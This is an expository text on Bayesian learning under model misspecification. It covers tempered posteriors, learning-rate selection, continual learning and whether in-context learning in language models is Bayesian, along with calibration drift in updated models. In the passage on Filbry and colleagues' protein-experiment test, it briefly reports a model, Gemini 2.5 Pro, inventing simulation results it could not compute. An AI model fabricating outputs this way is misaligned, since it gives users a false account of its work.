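$$\log\frac{\Pi(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{\Pi(\theta^* \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \log\frac{\Pi(\theta)}{\Pi(\theta^*)} + \sum_{i=1}^n \log\frac{p_\theta(x_i)}{p_{\theta^*}(x_i)}.$$

The prior contributes a fixed amount, while the sum grows with $n$. By the law of large numbers, the average term in the sum converges to its expected value under the truth:

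$$E_{P_0}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta^*}(x)}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0 \,\|\, P_{\theta^*}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0 \,\|\, P_\theta).$$

If $\theta^*$ is closer to the truth than $\theta$ in KL divergence, the expected log-likelihood ratio of $\theta$ to $\theta^*$ is negative, and the odds in favour of $\theta$ shrink exponentially. The argument holds even if neither hypothesis is true.

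Suppose a programmer accepts 50% of suggestions, but the learner's only hypotheses are 30% and 60%. The KL divergence from the truth is 0.087 for 30% and 0.020 for 60%, so each suggestion moves the log-odds towards 60% by 0.067 on average. After 200 suggestions, 100 of them accepted, odds that started even favor 60% by about 630,000 to one. From then on the learner forecasts 60% almost every time, and its calibration error stays at 10 percentage points.

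Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set of hypotheses, which Berk called the asymptotic carrier. The set may contain several hypotheses, and the posterior need not converge to any fixed distribution over them. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) give an example in the technical report *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. A learner assumes that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds for the 80% hypothesis by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 400 tosses, there is about a one in three chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by 20 or more. The odds are then at least $4^{20}$, or about a trillion to one, in favour of one of two equally bad hypotheses. The difference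 keeps returning to zero, so the learner later becomes just as sure of the other hypothesis.

When one hypothesis is strictly closest to the truth, the posterior can settle on it. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions for this and found that it happens in exponential families, which include the normal and coin-tossing models. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters, under two conditions that resemble Schwartz's. The prior must give enough probability to hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth is nearly minimal, and the model must not be too complex. They measure complexity by the number of convex sets needed to cover the competing hypotheses, and a test must be able to rule out each whole set. Because a convex set contains every mixture of its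 members, the test must also rule out mixtures that are not hypotheses in the model, which makes this condition harder to meet than its counterpart for a correct model. Sriram and Ramamoorthi (2014), in *Posterior consistency in misspecified models for i.n.i.d response*, avoid the convexity requirement by assuming that expected likelihood ratios vary continuously with the parameter.

The hypothesis closest to the truth can still be right about the quantity of interest. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner who wrongly assumes normal errors can still find the correct regression function, which gives the average outcome for each input. Sriram and Ramamoorthi show that a learner who assumes the wrong shape for the distribution can still find the correct quantile, such as the median.

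The closest hypothesis can also be useless. Jewson explains that a few outliers can move it a long way, because KL divergence heavily penalises a hypothesis that gives very low probability to something that happens. Suppose every journey takes 40 minutes, but software records 1% of them in seconds, as 2,400 instead of 40. A normal model with a fixed spread will eventually estimate an average of 63.6 minutes. The closest hypothesis also depends on $P_0$, so a misspecified learner whose actions determine which data it sees can change where its posterior settles.

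### The sandwich variance

Even when the posterior settles on a useful value, its width can be wrong. For a single parameter, call the derivative of $\log p_\theta(x)$ with respect to $\theta$ the score, and define two quantities at the closest value $\theta^*$:

$$V = -E_{P_0}\!\left[\frac{\partial^2}{\partial\theta^2}\log p_\theta(x)\right], \qquad J = \mathrm{Var}_{P_0}\!\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p_\theta(x)\right].$$

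$V$ measures how sharply the log-likelihood peaks, and $J$ measures how much its slope varies from one observation to the next. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) proves that for large $n$ the posterior is approximately normal, centred at the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta_n$ with variance $V^{-1}/n$.

The real spread of $\hat\theta_n$ across repeated samples is different. The scores average to zero at the estimate, and a linear approximation around $\theta^*$ then gives

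$$\hat\theta_n - \theta^* \approx V^{-1}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left.\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p_\theta(x_i)\right|_{\theta^*}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_n) \approx \frac{V^{-1} J\, V^{-1}}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the sandwich variance, because $J$ sits between two copies of $V^{-1}$. If the model is right, $J$ equals $V$, the sandwich reduces to $V^{-1}$, and posterior intervals have the correct coverage. If the model is wrong, the sandwich usually differs from $V^{-1}$, and more data do not correct the coverage because both variances shrink at the same rate.

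For example, suppose a learner assumes that observations are normal with unknown mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1, but their standard deviation is actually 2. The score is $x - \theta$, so $V = 1$ and $J = 4$. With a flat prior, the 95% interval for the mean extends $1.96/\sqrt n$ on either side of the sample average, whose actual standard deviation is $2/\sqrt n$. The interval therefore extends only 0.98 of those standard deviations each way and covers the true mean about 67% of the time.

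The predictive interval for the next observation is too narrow by the same factor. The learner's predictive variance is $1 + 1/n$, but the actual variance of the forecast error is $4(1 + 1/n)$. The ratio is again four, so a nominal 95% interval covers 67% of new observations.

| Observations | Posterior standard deviation | Actual standard deviation of the estimate | Coverage for the mean | Coverage for the next observation |
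|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 67% | 67% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 67% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 67% | 67% |

This learner is consistent for the mean but permanently overconfident. By Dawid's theorem, it also assigns probability 1 to its predictive intervals covering 95% of outcomes in the long run. Kleijn and van der Vaart let the true standard deviation vary in the same example and show that the interval for the mean can have coverage arbitrarily close to 0% or 100%. If the true standard deviation is 100, the interval covers the mean less than 2% of the time. At 0.5, coverage is above 99.9%, and the intervals are twice as wide as they should be.

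### Counting the same evidence more than once

A learner can make the same error even when it assumes the right distribution for each observation. Suppose the data are $N(\theta, 1)$, but software records every observation four times and the learner treats the copies as independent. The sample average is unchanged, and its standard deviation is still $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ distinct observations. But the log-likelihood is four times as large, so the posterior standard deviation is only $1/(2\sqrt n)$. The 95% interval again extends 0.98 standard deviations of the sample average each way and covers $\theta$ 67% of the time. With 100 copies of each observation, coverage falls to about 16%.

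A model that treats repeated records as independent is misspecified. Such records can easily arise in deployment, for instance when a user retries one request several times and each attempt is logged as a separate reaction. Repeatedly fitting a model to its own answers carries a similar risk, because the answers add records without adding independent evidence about the world.

Duplication is harder to notice than a wrong standard deviation because it has little effect on the forecasts once $n$ is large. The learner's predictive variance is $1 + 1/(4n)$ instead of $1 + 1/n$, so its 95% predictive intervals still contain about 95% of new observations. Letting the learner estimate the standard deviation would fix the earlier example, because the model would then contain the truth, but it would not help here, because copying observations barely changes their estimated spread.

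### A regression that favours the wrong models

In these examples the posterior at least settles on the closest hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) simulated an ordinary regression problem in which the posterior did not settle on it for a long time.

The learner predicts a number $Y$ from up to 50 predictors. It averages over linear models that use none of the predictors, the first one, the first two, and so on, and its prior favours the smaller models. Every hypothesis assumes that the noise has the same variance for all inputs. To generate each data point, the researchers toss a fair coin. On heads, all the predictors and $Y$ are exactly zero, which makes an "easy" point. On tails, the predictors are random and

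$$Y = 0.1\,(X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4) + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance 1/20. The model is wrong only about the noise, which is absent at half the points. The closest hypothesis uses exactly the first four predictors, has the correct coefficients and sets the noise variance to 1/40, the average over both kinds of point. It gives the best predictions in the model and correctly states its own average squared error.

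Although the easy points lie exactly on the correct regression line, the posterior put most of its probability on models with far too many predictors as data arrived. According to the technical report, the average squared error over the first 100 observations was about three times that of the closest hypothesis. The learner also predicted smaller errors than it made. It recovered with very large samples, but recovery took much longer with 100 available predictors than with 50. When the data instead had constant noise, the extra predictors did no harm.

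Grünwald and van Ommen infer, but have not proved, that the learner would never recover if it had infinitely many predictors. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved such a result for a more artificial classification problem. Grünwald and van Ommen call their own design "evilly chosen", but they report that the effect persists on a smaller scale when the easy points have a little noise.

This happens because a mixture of hypotheses need not resemble any of them. The large models' predictions differ away from zero and are similar near it, so averaging them gives a predictive distribution that is very narrow at the easy points and wider elsewhere. This matches the uneven noise better than any single hypothesis can. The mixture therefore gets a better logarithmic score than the closest hypothesis, even though each hypothesis in it is poor and their average gives the wrong regression line. Grünwald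 and van Ommen call this hypercompression. By about 90 observations, the mixture's lead was so large that the learner's prior gave such a lead a probability below $e^{-30}$.

As the technical report says, a user who cares only about the logarithmic score has no reason to change anything. The problem affects users who want the regression line or an accurate estimate of squared error.

### Tempering the likelihood

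The proposed repair is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$, which statisticians call the learning rate:

$$\Pi_\eta(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \propto \Pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p_\theta(x_i)^{\eta}.$$

Raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ gives a tempered posterior. At $\eta = 1$ it is the ordinary posterior, and at $\eta = 0$ the learner ignores the data. For a fixed $\eta$, updating in batches still gives the same result as updating on all the data at once.

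A rate of 1/4 counts each observation as a quarter of one, which exactly undoes the fourfold duplication. It also gives the interval for the mean the correct 95% coverage when the true standard deviation is 2, because the posterior variance becomes $4/n$. It does not correct the forecasts in that case, because under every hypothesis the next observation still has a standard deviation of 1. Coverage of new observations therefore stays near 67% in large samples.

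Grünwald and van Ommen also have an argument for why tempering can restore concentration. Let $p_0$ be the true density and replace each hypothesis with

$$p^{(\eta)}_\theta(x) = p_0(x)\left(\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta^*}(x)}\right)^{\eta}.$$

At $\theta = \theta^*$ the ratio is one, so the new model contains the truth. If $\eta$ is small enough, each new density has a total of at most one, and we can make the model valid by assigning any missing probability to an outcome that never occurs. When we apply Bayes' theorem to this model, the factors that do not involve $\theta$ cancel, leaving the prior times $p_\theta(x)^\eta$. The tempered posterior is therefore the ordinary posterior for a correctly specified model, and the usual consistency theorems apply to it.

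In the normal example with true mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the total for each $\theta$ is $\exp[\eta\theta^2(4\eta - 1)/2]$. It is at most one exactly when $\eta \le 1/4$, and $\eta = 1/4$ is also the rate that corrects the interval's width. Using a rate below one slows learning by a factor of roughly $1/\eta$.

Tempering changes how fast the posterior concentrates and how wide it is, but not which hypotheses it concentrates on. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) shows that tempered and ordinary posteriors, when both are consistent, accumulate at the same hypotheses even in a misspecified model. The learner with the badly recorded journeys would still settle on 63.6 minutes under tempering. Jewson reviews methods that change where the posterior concentrates by replacing the log-likelihood with a loss function less sensitive to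 outliers.

### Choosing the rate

The critical rate depends on the true distribution, which the learner does not know. Estimating $\eta$ in the usual Bayesian way, as one more unknown, fails in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments. This method favours the rate that gives the mixture the best logarithmic score, and hypercompression makes that score look good at rates near one.

Their SafeBayes algorithm changes the score. It tries 25 rates between 1 and $2^{-8}$ and, for each one, goes through the data in order. Before each observation it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier data, and then it adds up

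$$\sum_{i=1}^n E_{\theta \sim \Pi_\eta(\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(x_i)\bigr].$$

For each rate, the algorithm adds up the expected loss from drawing one hypothesis from the posterior and predicting with it alone, then picks the rate with the smallest total. A mixture of bad hypotheses does badly by this measure, even if their average prediction is good.

On a polynomial version of the regression problem, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4. In the main experiment it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the model was right and far better when it was wrong. With the wrong model it needed about twice as many observations to reach a given error, as one would expect when half the points carry little information. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their supplementary material that some problems of misspecification are beyond both tempering and SafeBayes.

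SafeBayes is designed for concentration, which may not give intervals the right coverage. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that methods for estimating the learning rate reflect different goals. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, compared several of these methods on misspecified models. Generalized posterior calibration, which refits the model to resampled data and adjusts the rate until the intervals reach their nominal coverage, tended to give the best coverage. Every method did well in some examples, but in others the misspecification was too severe for any of them.

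Repeated refitting takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for methods that need less. Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, proposed choosing the rate by checking whether data simulated from the fitted model resemble the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) tested this idea mathematically on the Gaussian linear model. If the noise variance is known, the check gives the same result at every rate. If it is unknown and the learner uses a standard uninformative prior, the result does not depend on the data, so the method fixes the rate before any data are observed. Zafar and Nicholls had presented their method as exploratory, and their encouraging results came from a much more complex model.

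Another approach is to choose the learning rate $\eta$ so that the posterior variance matches the sandwich variance. With one parameter, the tempered variance $1/(\eta V n)$ matches it when $\eta = V/J$, which is 1/4 in the normal example. In *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, Onizuka (2026) derives a formula for $\eta$ with several parameters. One version never exceeds the rate from an older matching method, so its posteriors are at least as wide, and it tended to reduce undercoverage in numerical examples.

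Jewson points out, though, that a single rate cannot in general correct the intervals for several parameters. Suppose a learner estimates two means and assumes a standard deviation of 1 for both, when the true values are 2 and 1. A rate of 1/4 corrects the interval for the first mean, but the second requires a rate of 1. Some methods therefore reshape the log-likelihood separately in each direction.

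Both resampling and the sandwich formula also depend on knowing which records are independent. If software has stored every observation four times and the sandwich formula treats the copies as independent, the estimated $J$ equals $V$ and the formula returns a rate of 1. Resampling individual records gives the same wrong answer. Both methods have to treat each group of four copies as one observation to find the correct rate of 1/4.

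## Neural networks as approximate recursive learners

The learners described so far carry their whole posterior from one batch of data to the next. A neural network cannot do this because its hypotheses are the possible settings of its weights, and a posterior over billions of weights has no usable formula and is too large to store. Ordinary training keeps a single setting and adjusts it to reduce the loss on the new data. That loss leaves out the old data, so a network that trains on a second task can quickly get worse at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

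*The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) surveys a family of methods that use the recursive rule to prevent it. In logarithms, with a dataset $D_t$ at each step, that rule is

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_1,\dots,D_t) = \log p(D_t \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_1,\dots,D_{t-1}) + \text{constant},$$

where $\theta$ now stands for all the network's weights. A network that kept the old posterior exactly could delete the old data and forget nothing. In practice, each method replaces the old posterior with something simple enough to store.

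### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in 2017. It replaces the old log-posterior with a parabola in each weight. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, gives the derivation. After training on task A, the weights $\theta_A^*$ sit at a local peak of the log-posterior. The slope there is zero, so close to the peak only the curvature matters. Training on task B then minimises

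$$-\log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_A F_{A,i}\,(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i}^*)^2.$$

Here $F_{A,i}$ is the Fisher information that task A carries about weight $i$, so the penalty holds the weights that task A relies on near their old values and lets the others move. In the derivation $\lambda_A$ is the number of examples in task A, but in practice researchers tune it.

The parabola amounts to a normal approximation of the posterior that ignores all correlations between weights. Huszár notes that with finite data such approximations tend to understate the posterior's spread, so the learner assigns too little uncertainty to its weights.

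At the third task, EWC needs the posterior given A and B, but the data from A are gone. It has to fit its next parabola to the likelihood of B plus the parabola for A. The curvature for task A still comes from $\theta_A^*$, although the weights have since moved to $\theta_B^*$. If the loss on task A curves differently at the new position, no later step can detect the difference. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018), whose method keeps some of the correlations between weights, notes that its sequential fit has a different centre and different curvature from a single fit to all the data.

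Huszár also found that EWC, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues described it, counts early data more than once. It uses a separate penalty for each old task, centred on the network's weights at the end of that task. But the penalty for task A had already pulled $\theta_B^*$ towards $\theta_A^*$, so penalising distance from both points counts task A again. Suppose a network has one weight, and three equally large tasks, A, B and C, have exactly parabolic losses with minima at 0, 1 and 2. Training on all three together gives 1. Training on A and then B leaves the weight at 0.5. After task C, a single penalty of double strength centred on 0.5 gives the correct value of 1, while separate penalties centred on 0 and 0.5 give 0.83, because they count task A one and a half times and task B only half. Tuning the $\lambda$ values can hide this bias.

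*Progress & Compress* (2018) uses a single penalty centred on the latest weights and multiplies the old terms by a factor below one, so the influence of old tasks gradually fades. This forgetting is deliberate, and it also limits how long an early error can affect the model.

### How errors accumulate

Variational continual learning (VCL) replaces the posterior with a distribution $q_t$ from some simple family, typically a separate normal distribution for each weight. Melo, Abate and Gal (2024), in *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning*, write its objective, which training maximises, as

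$$E_{\theta \sim q_t}\bigl[\log p(D_t \mid \theta)\bigr] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1}).$$

The expected log-likelihood rewards fitting the new task, and the KL divergence penalises moving away from the previous approximation. If $q_t$ could take any shape, the best choice would be exactly what Bayes' theorem gives with $q_{t-1}$ as the prior. Because its shape is restricted, each fit leaves some error $\delta_t(\theta)$ in the log-density:

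$$\log q_t(\theta) = \log q_{t-1}(\theta) + \log p(D_t \mid \theta) + \delta_t(\theta) + \text{constant}.$$

Substituting this into itself, back to the original prior, gives

$$\log q_T(\theta) = \log p(\theta \mid D_1,\dots,D_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t(\theta) + \text{constant}.$$

Every past error remains at full size. Errors may cancel by chance, and later data may outweigh them, but the method cannot correct them because it has discarded the data that would reveal them.

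Even a small error can make the learner badly overconfident if it recurs at every update. Suppose each of 20 tasks supplies one equally noisy measurement of the same quantity, the learner starts from a flat prior, and every fit makes the posterior 10% too precise. By the end, the learner has counted the first measurement $1.1^{20}$, or about 6.7, times and the last one 1.1 times, so the approximation alone has the same effect as duplicating records. The learner's 95% interval covers the truth only about 67% of the time.

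Melo and colleagues reduce the problem by tying each new approximation to the last $n$ approximations instead of only the latest, so one bad approximation accounts for only $1/n$ of the penalty. The method also needs the likelihoods of recent tasks, so it has to keep some of their data. They tested it on a hard version of a benchmark in which each task shuffles the pixels of handwritten digits differently. Average accuracy after all the tasks was about 90%, well above that of ordinary VCL.

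A more accurate approximation also helps when it is computationally feasible. In *On Sequential Maximum a Posteriori Inference for Continual Learning*, Zhu and Kuruoğlu (2024) used a full quadratic approximation, including correlations, with features from a fixed pre-trained network. In many image tests, this performed nearly as well as training on all the tasks together. The approach does not scale to large networks, so it is unlikely to help when a company updates all of a model's weights.

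### Whether better inference removes forgetting

Split-MNIST, a standard test, divides images of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. A network that learns these tasks in sequence with VCL retains barely more of the earlier ones than a network trained in the ordinary way, unless it has a separate output layer for each task. In *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) asked whether VCL's crude approximation caused this forgetting.

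They replaced it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the true posterior if it runs for long enough. This method is slow, so they could only use a tiny network with two layers and ten hidden units, on five tasks that each involved separating two classes of points in a plane. After each task, they fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the samples and used the mixture as the prior for the next task.

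The network still forgot. When it was trained on all five tasks at once, it classified every test point correctly, so weights that solve all five exist. VCL with separate output layers did better than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which suggests that the separate layers preserved the knowledge and the posterior contributed little.

Exact recursion would not have forgotten here, because it would arrive at the posterior for all five tasks, which classifies everything correctly. Inference within each task was close to exact, but the prior passed to the next task was a mixture fitted to samples. Kessler and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the mixture, which they say gave too little probability to weights that later tasks needed. The mixture had passed a reasonable check, since samples from it predicted the current task as well as the original samples did. An approximate posterior can therefore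 predict the current data well and still have lost information that the next update needs.

They also gave an example in which inference is exact and performance on the old task still collapses. A learner estimates a single mean from normally distributed data. The first 110 observations come from a distribution centred on −1 and the next 110 from one centred on 1. The estimate moves to about −1 and then back to about 0, which fits neither task. With 20 observations from the first task and 200 from the second, the estimate ends near 0.82.

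This is the misspecification described in the previous section, because no single mean describes both tasks. The final estimate does not depend on the order of the data, so the learner has not lost any information about the first task, but its model cannot use that information. A mixture model with two means would solve this case, but a developer who does not know which tasks are coming cannot be sure of choosing a suitable model in advance.

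Kessler and colleagues concluded that researchers should model how the tasks arise instead of tracking a posterior over weights. Their method represents each class by a typical point in the network's feature space and keeps 200 old examples per task. It reached 93.7% on Split-MNIST, compared with 33.0% for VCL without stored examples and 53.0% with them.

### Updating inside the prompt

A language model can also learn with fixed weights, by reading examples in its prompt and predicting the next one. Several researchers have proposed that this in-context learning is implicit Bayesian updating. If it is, and the order of the examples carries no information, the model's forecasts must form a martingale.

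In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this on six models: Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, they showed a model 50 simulated coin tosses and had it generate more, one at a time, with each new toss conditioned on all the previous ones. They repeated this many times from the same 50 tosses. The generated tosses contain no new evidence about the coin, so the average result should be the same at every position in the sequence. They also tested whether the relation between an earlier toss and a later one stayed the same however far apart they were. For comparison, they ran both tests on a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior.

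Most models passed over 25 generated tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common over 100 tosses. A long sequence is a hard test for any approximation. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100, so the researchers mostly kept their sequences short. But with normally distributed numbers instead of coin tosses, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main experiment, even on short sequences. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated from the Bayesian learner on simulated patient records written as text.

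Uncertainty also failed to shrink as it should with more data. Falck and colleagues measured how much the generated sequences differed from one another as the number of observed tosses grew. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the spread fell more slowly than a Bayesian learner's, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few tosses. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian learner.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a similar test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same question repeatedly within one prompt. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Fine-tuning the models to match their own later probabilities removed much of the drift, but the effect on calibration was mixed. Reducing drift does not guarantee better calibration, because a model that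 steadily gives the wrong answer 90% probability still satisfies the martingale property. With five sample answers in the prompt, the fine-tuned Llama had an ECE of 0.067 on one set of commonsense questions, down from 0.107 when the original model answered directly. With one sample answer, its ECE on a set of science questions rose from 0.125 to 0.194.

A failed martingale test can also be hard to interpret. *Martingale Score* (2025) regresses the change in a model's belief on its initial belief. The slope should be zero for a Bayesian, but only under the learner's own probabilities. On real evidence, a Bayesian with an overconfident prior would tend to move back from extreme beliefs, which would produce a nonzero slope.

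The newest test compares models' answers directly with those of Bayes' theorem. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments. They gave each model the prior, the exact probabilities governing the experiments and the results so far, then asked for the posterior. Models that had to answer immediately were far from the correct posterior after only a few experiments. Recent models came close to it when they reasoned step by step, regardless of the number of experiments.

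In a harder version, the likelihoods have no closed form. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly worked out that it needed a simulation, but it had no way to run one and made up the results. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and nearly matched the exact answer.

These results are compatible with those of Falck and colleagues, because a model that can apply Bayes' theorem when given the prior and likelihood may still violate it in its unprompted forecasts. Its beliefs may also not persist between conversations. When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate conversations, the probabilities were inconsistent in more than half the scenarios for almost every model and type of inconsistency. When the questions were asked within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for a smaller model, Gemma.

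### Coverage falls before accuracy

Li, Piccoli and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration of Continual Learning Models*, made the first empirical study of how updating a model's weights on new tasks affects its calibration. They used handwritten digits, photographs, satellite images and Atari games, with labels that the model had no part in producing. They found that methods for reducing forgetting do not by themselves produce calibrated models. The usual fix, temperature scaling, divides the network's logits (its raw scores for each answer) by a number fitted on held-out data. In continual learning, the available held-out data come from the newest task, so temperature scaling does not ensure calibration on older tasks. Li and colleagues stored some held-out examples from earlier tasks and recalibrated on old and new examples together, which often improved calibration substantially.

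Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, extended the question to language models. They fine-tuned five models (Pythia with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, Llama-3 with 1 and 8 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion) on eight sequences of tasks. Seven sequences consisted of classification or multiple-choice questions, such as general questions followed by legal ones, or news articles on changing topics. The eighth involved writing code, where the standard coverage guarantee does not apply, so the main averages exclude it. Each task had 10,000 training examples. After training on each task, they tested the model on all the tasks it had seen so far.

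They measured coverage with conformal prediction. The score of an answer is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it, and the prediction set contains every answer whose score is at or below a threshold. They set the threshold to give 90% coverage under an earlier version of the model and kept it fixed as training continued.

In the most extreme case, Llama-3 8B's coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 over five tasks, while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Across the seven classification sequences, coverage loss was about 3.4 times accuracy loss, though the average losses of 20.6 and 5.4 points give a ratio of 3.8. The table shows the losses, in percentage points, on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and on a mixed sequence that combines several kinds of change.

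| Model | GLUE: coverage | GLUE: accuracy | Mixed: coverage | Mixed: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 18 | 8 | 28 | 12 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 15 | 6 | 26 | 10 |
| Llama-3 1B | 14 | 4 | 24 | 9 |
| Llama-3 8B | 31 | 3 | 33 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 22 | 4 | 30 | 8 |

Shihab and colleagues suggest that larger models lose more coverage because their probabilities are more concentrated, so a small change in the weights moves the scores further. The two Llama models fit this pattern, but the larger Pythia model lost slightly less coverage than the smaller one, so the evidence for an effect of size is weak.

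In one of their most striking results, Pythia 1.4B's coverage on MNLI fell from 0.87 to 0.34 when the model trained on an unrelated task, judging the sentiment of film reviews, while its accuracy on MNLI changed by only two points. But its accuracy had little room to fall, because MNLI offers three possible answers and the model had started at 30%, no better than guessing.

### Why an old threshold goes stale

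Accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first, while coverage depends on how much probability it gives the correct answer. If the threshold admits every answer with a probability of at least 20%, and the correct answer to a question is B, then B is covered whenever it receives at least 20%, even if another answer ranks first.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
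| Before the update | 55% | 30% | 15% | A, B |
| After the update | 80% | 12% | 8% | A |

The model is wrong in the same way as before, but B is no longer in the set. If this happens on many questions, coverage collapses while accuracy stays the same.

In general, let $F_{\mathrm{old}}(s)$ be the share of correct answers with a score of at most $s$ under the old model, and $F_{\mathrm{new}}(s)$ the share under the new one. Coverage at the old threshold $\hat q$ changes from $F_{\mathrm{old}}(\hat q)$ to $F_{\mathrm{new}}(\hat q)$, so

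$$F_{\mathrm{old}}(\hat q) - F_{\mathrm{new}}(\hat q) \;\le\; \sup_s \bigl|F_{\mathrm{old}}(s) - F_{\mathrm{new}}(s)\bigr|.$$

The right-hand side is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two curves. It can grow because either the model or the questions have changed. Shihab and colleagues bound the two effects separately and conclude that changes in the model dominated in their experiments.

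They checked this on Pythia 1.4B's run through the GLUE tasks. The distance between the score distributions explained 89% of the variance in coverage drift, while the change in accuracy explained only 18%, so a developer who monitors only accuracy would miss most of the loss. The distance and coverage drift were always likely to move together, because coverage drift is the gap between the two curves at one point and the distance is the largest such gap.

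### Why more training makes models overconfident

Training tends to concentrate a model's probabilities. The usual loss is $-\log p$ for the correct label, which keeps falling as $p$ approaches one, so training continues to raise the model's confidence in answers it already gets right. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang et al., 2026) tracked calibration through single training runs of image classifiers and of Llama3-8B. In each case, ECE reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. One image classifier trained for 200 rounds was best calibrated at round 60. By the end, it was nearly as confident about images it had once found ambiguous as about easy ones.

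The EUA-Cal method saves the early version and trains again with two extra penalties. One is the KL divergence from the early version's predictions to the current ones. The other compares the current predictions with how close each example lies to the typical member of each class in the early version's feature space. On a set of hard science questions, the method cut Llama3-8B's ECE from 17.2% to 3.6%, while accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.9%. Using a later, more accurate version instead gave an ECE of 9.7%, so much of the benefit came from choosing an early one.

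EWC anchors the weights to an earlier state, whereas EUA-Cal anchors the predictions, which seems better suited to preserving uncertainty. But these were single training runs. In a long series of updates, an early version would not have been trained on later tasks, so a developer would need some way to keep choosing new anchors.

### Calibration replay

Methods that protect accuracy do not solve the coverage problem. Shihab and colleagues tried ten of them with Llama-3 8B on the mixed sequence, where ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy by 8.3 points and coverage by 33.1. EWC cut those losses to 4.1 points of accuracy and 28.5 of coverage, and mixing in 5% of the old training examples cut them to 1.7 and 22.8.

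Their solution, calibration replay, leaves the model alone and updates the threshold.

1. For each task, the developer sets aside 200 labelled examples and never trains on them.
2. After every update, the new model scores the correct answers to all these examples.
3. For each task, the 181st smallest of the 200 scores becomes the new threshold for 90% coverage.

This restores the conformal guarantee, because the new model has never trained on the stored examples and a new question from the same task is exchangeable with them. On the mixed sequence, coverage loss fell from 33.1 points to 1.8. The researchers compared several other ways of recalibrating the same model.

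| Method | Coverage loss (points) |
|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold | 33.1 |
| One threshold from the latest task | 12.8 |
| A separate temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold from all tasks pooled | 5.6 |
| Calibration replay, 200 examples per task | 1.8 |
| 1,000 fresh examples per task | 1.1 |

Pooling does worse because it guarantees 90% coverage only on average across tasks, so one task may get 98% and another 82%. Smaller buffers also do worse, losing 4.8 points at 50 examples per task. The guarantee holds only on average over the buffers one might have drawn, and coverage from a particular 50-example buffer typically differs from 90% by about four points.

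Calibration replay changes only the sets, so the model's probabilities remain as overconfident as before. A program that uses those probabilities directly, for example to decide when to ask a human, would still need a separate correction. Calibration replay can also restore coverage by making the sets larger, and a set that contains every possible answer is useless even though it is always correct.

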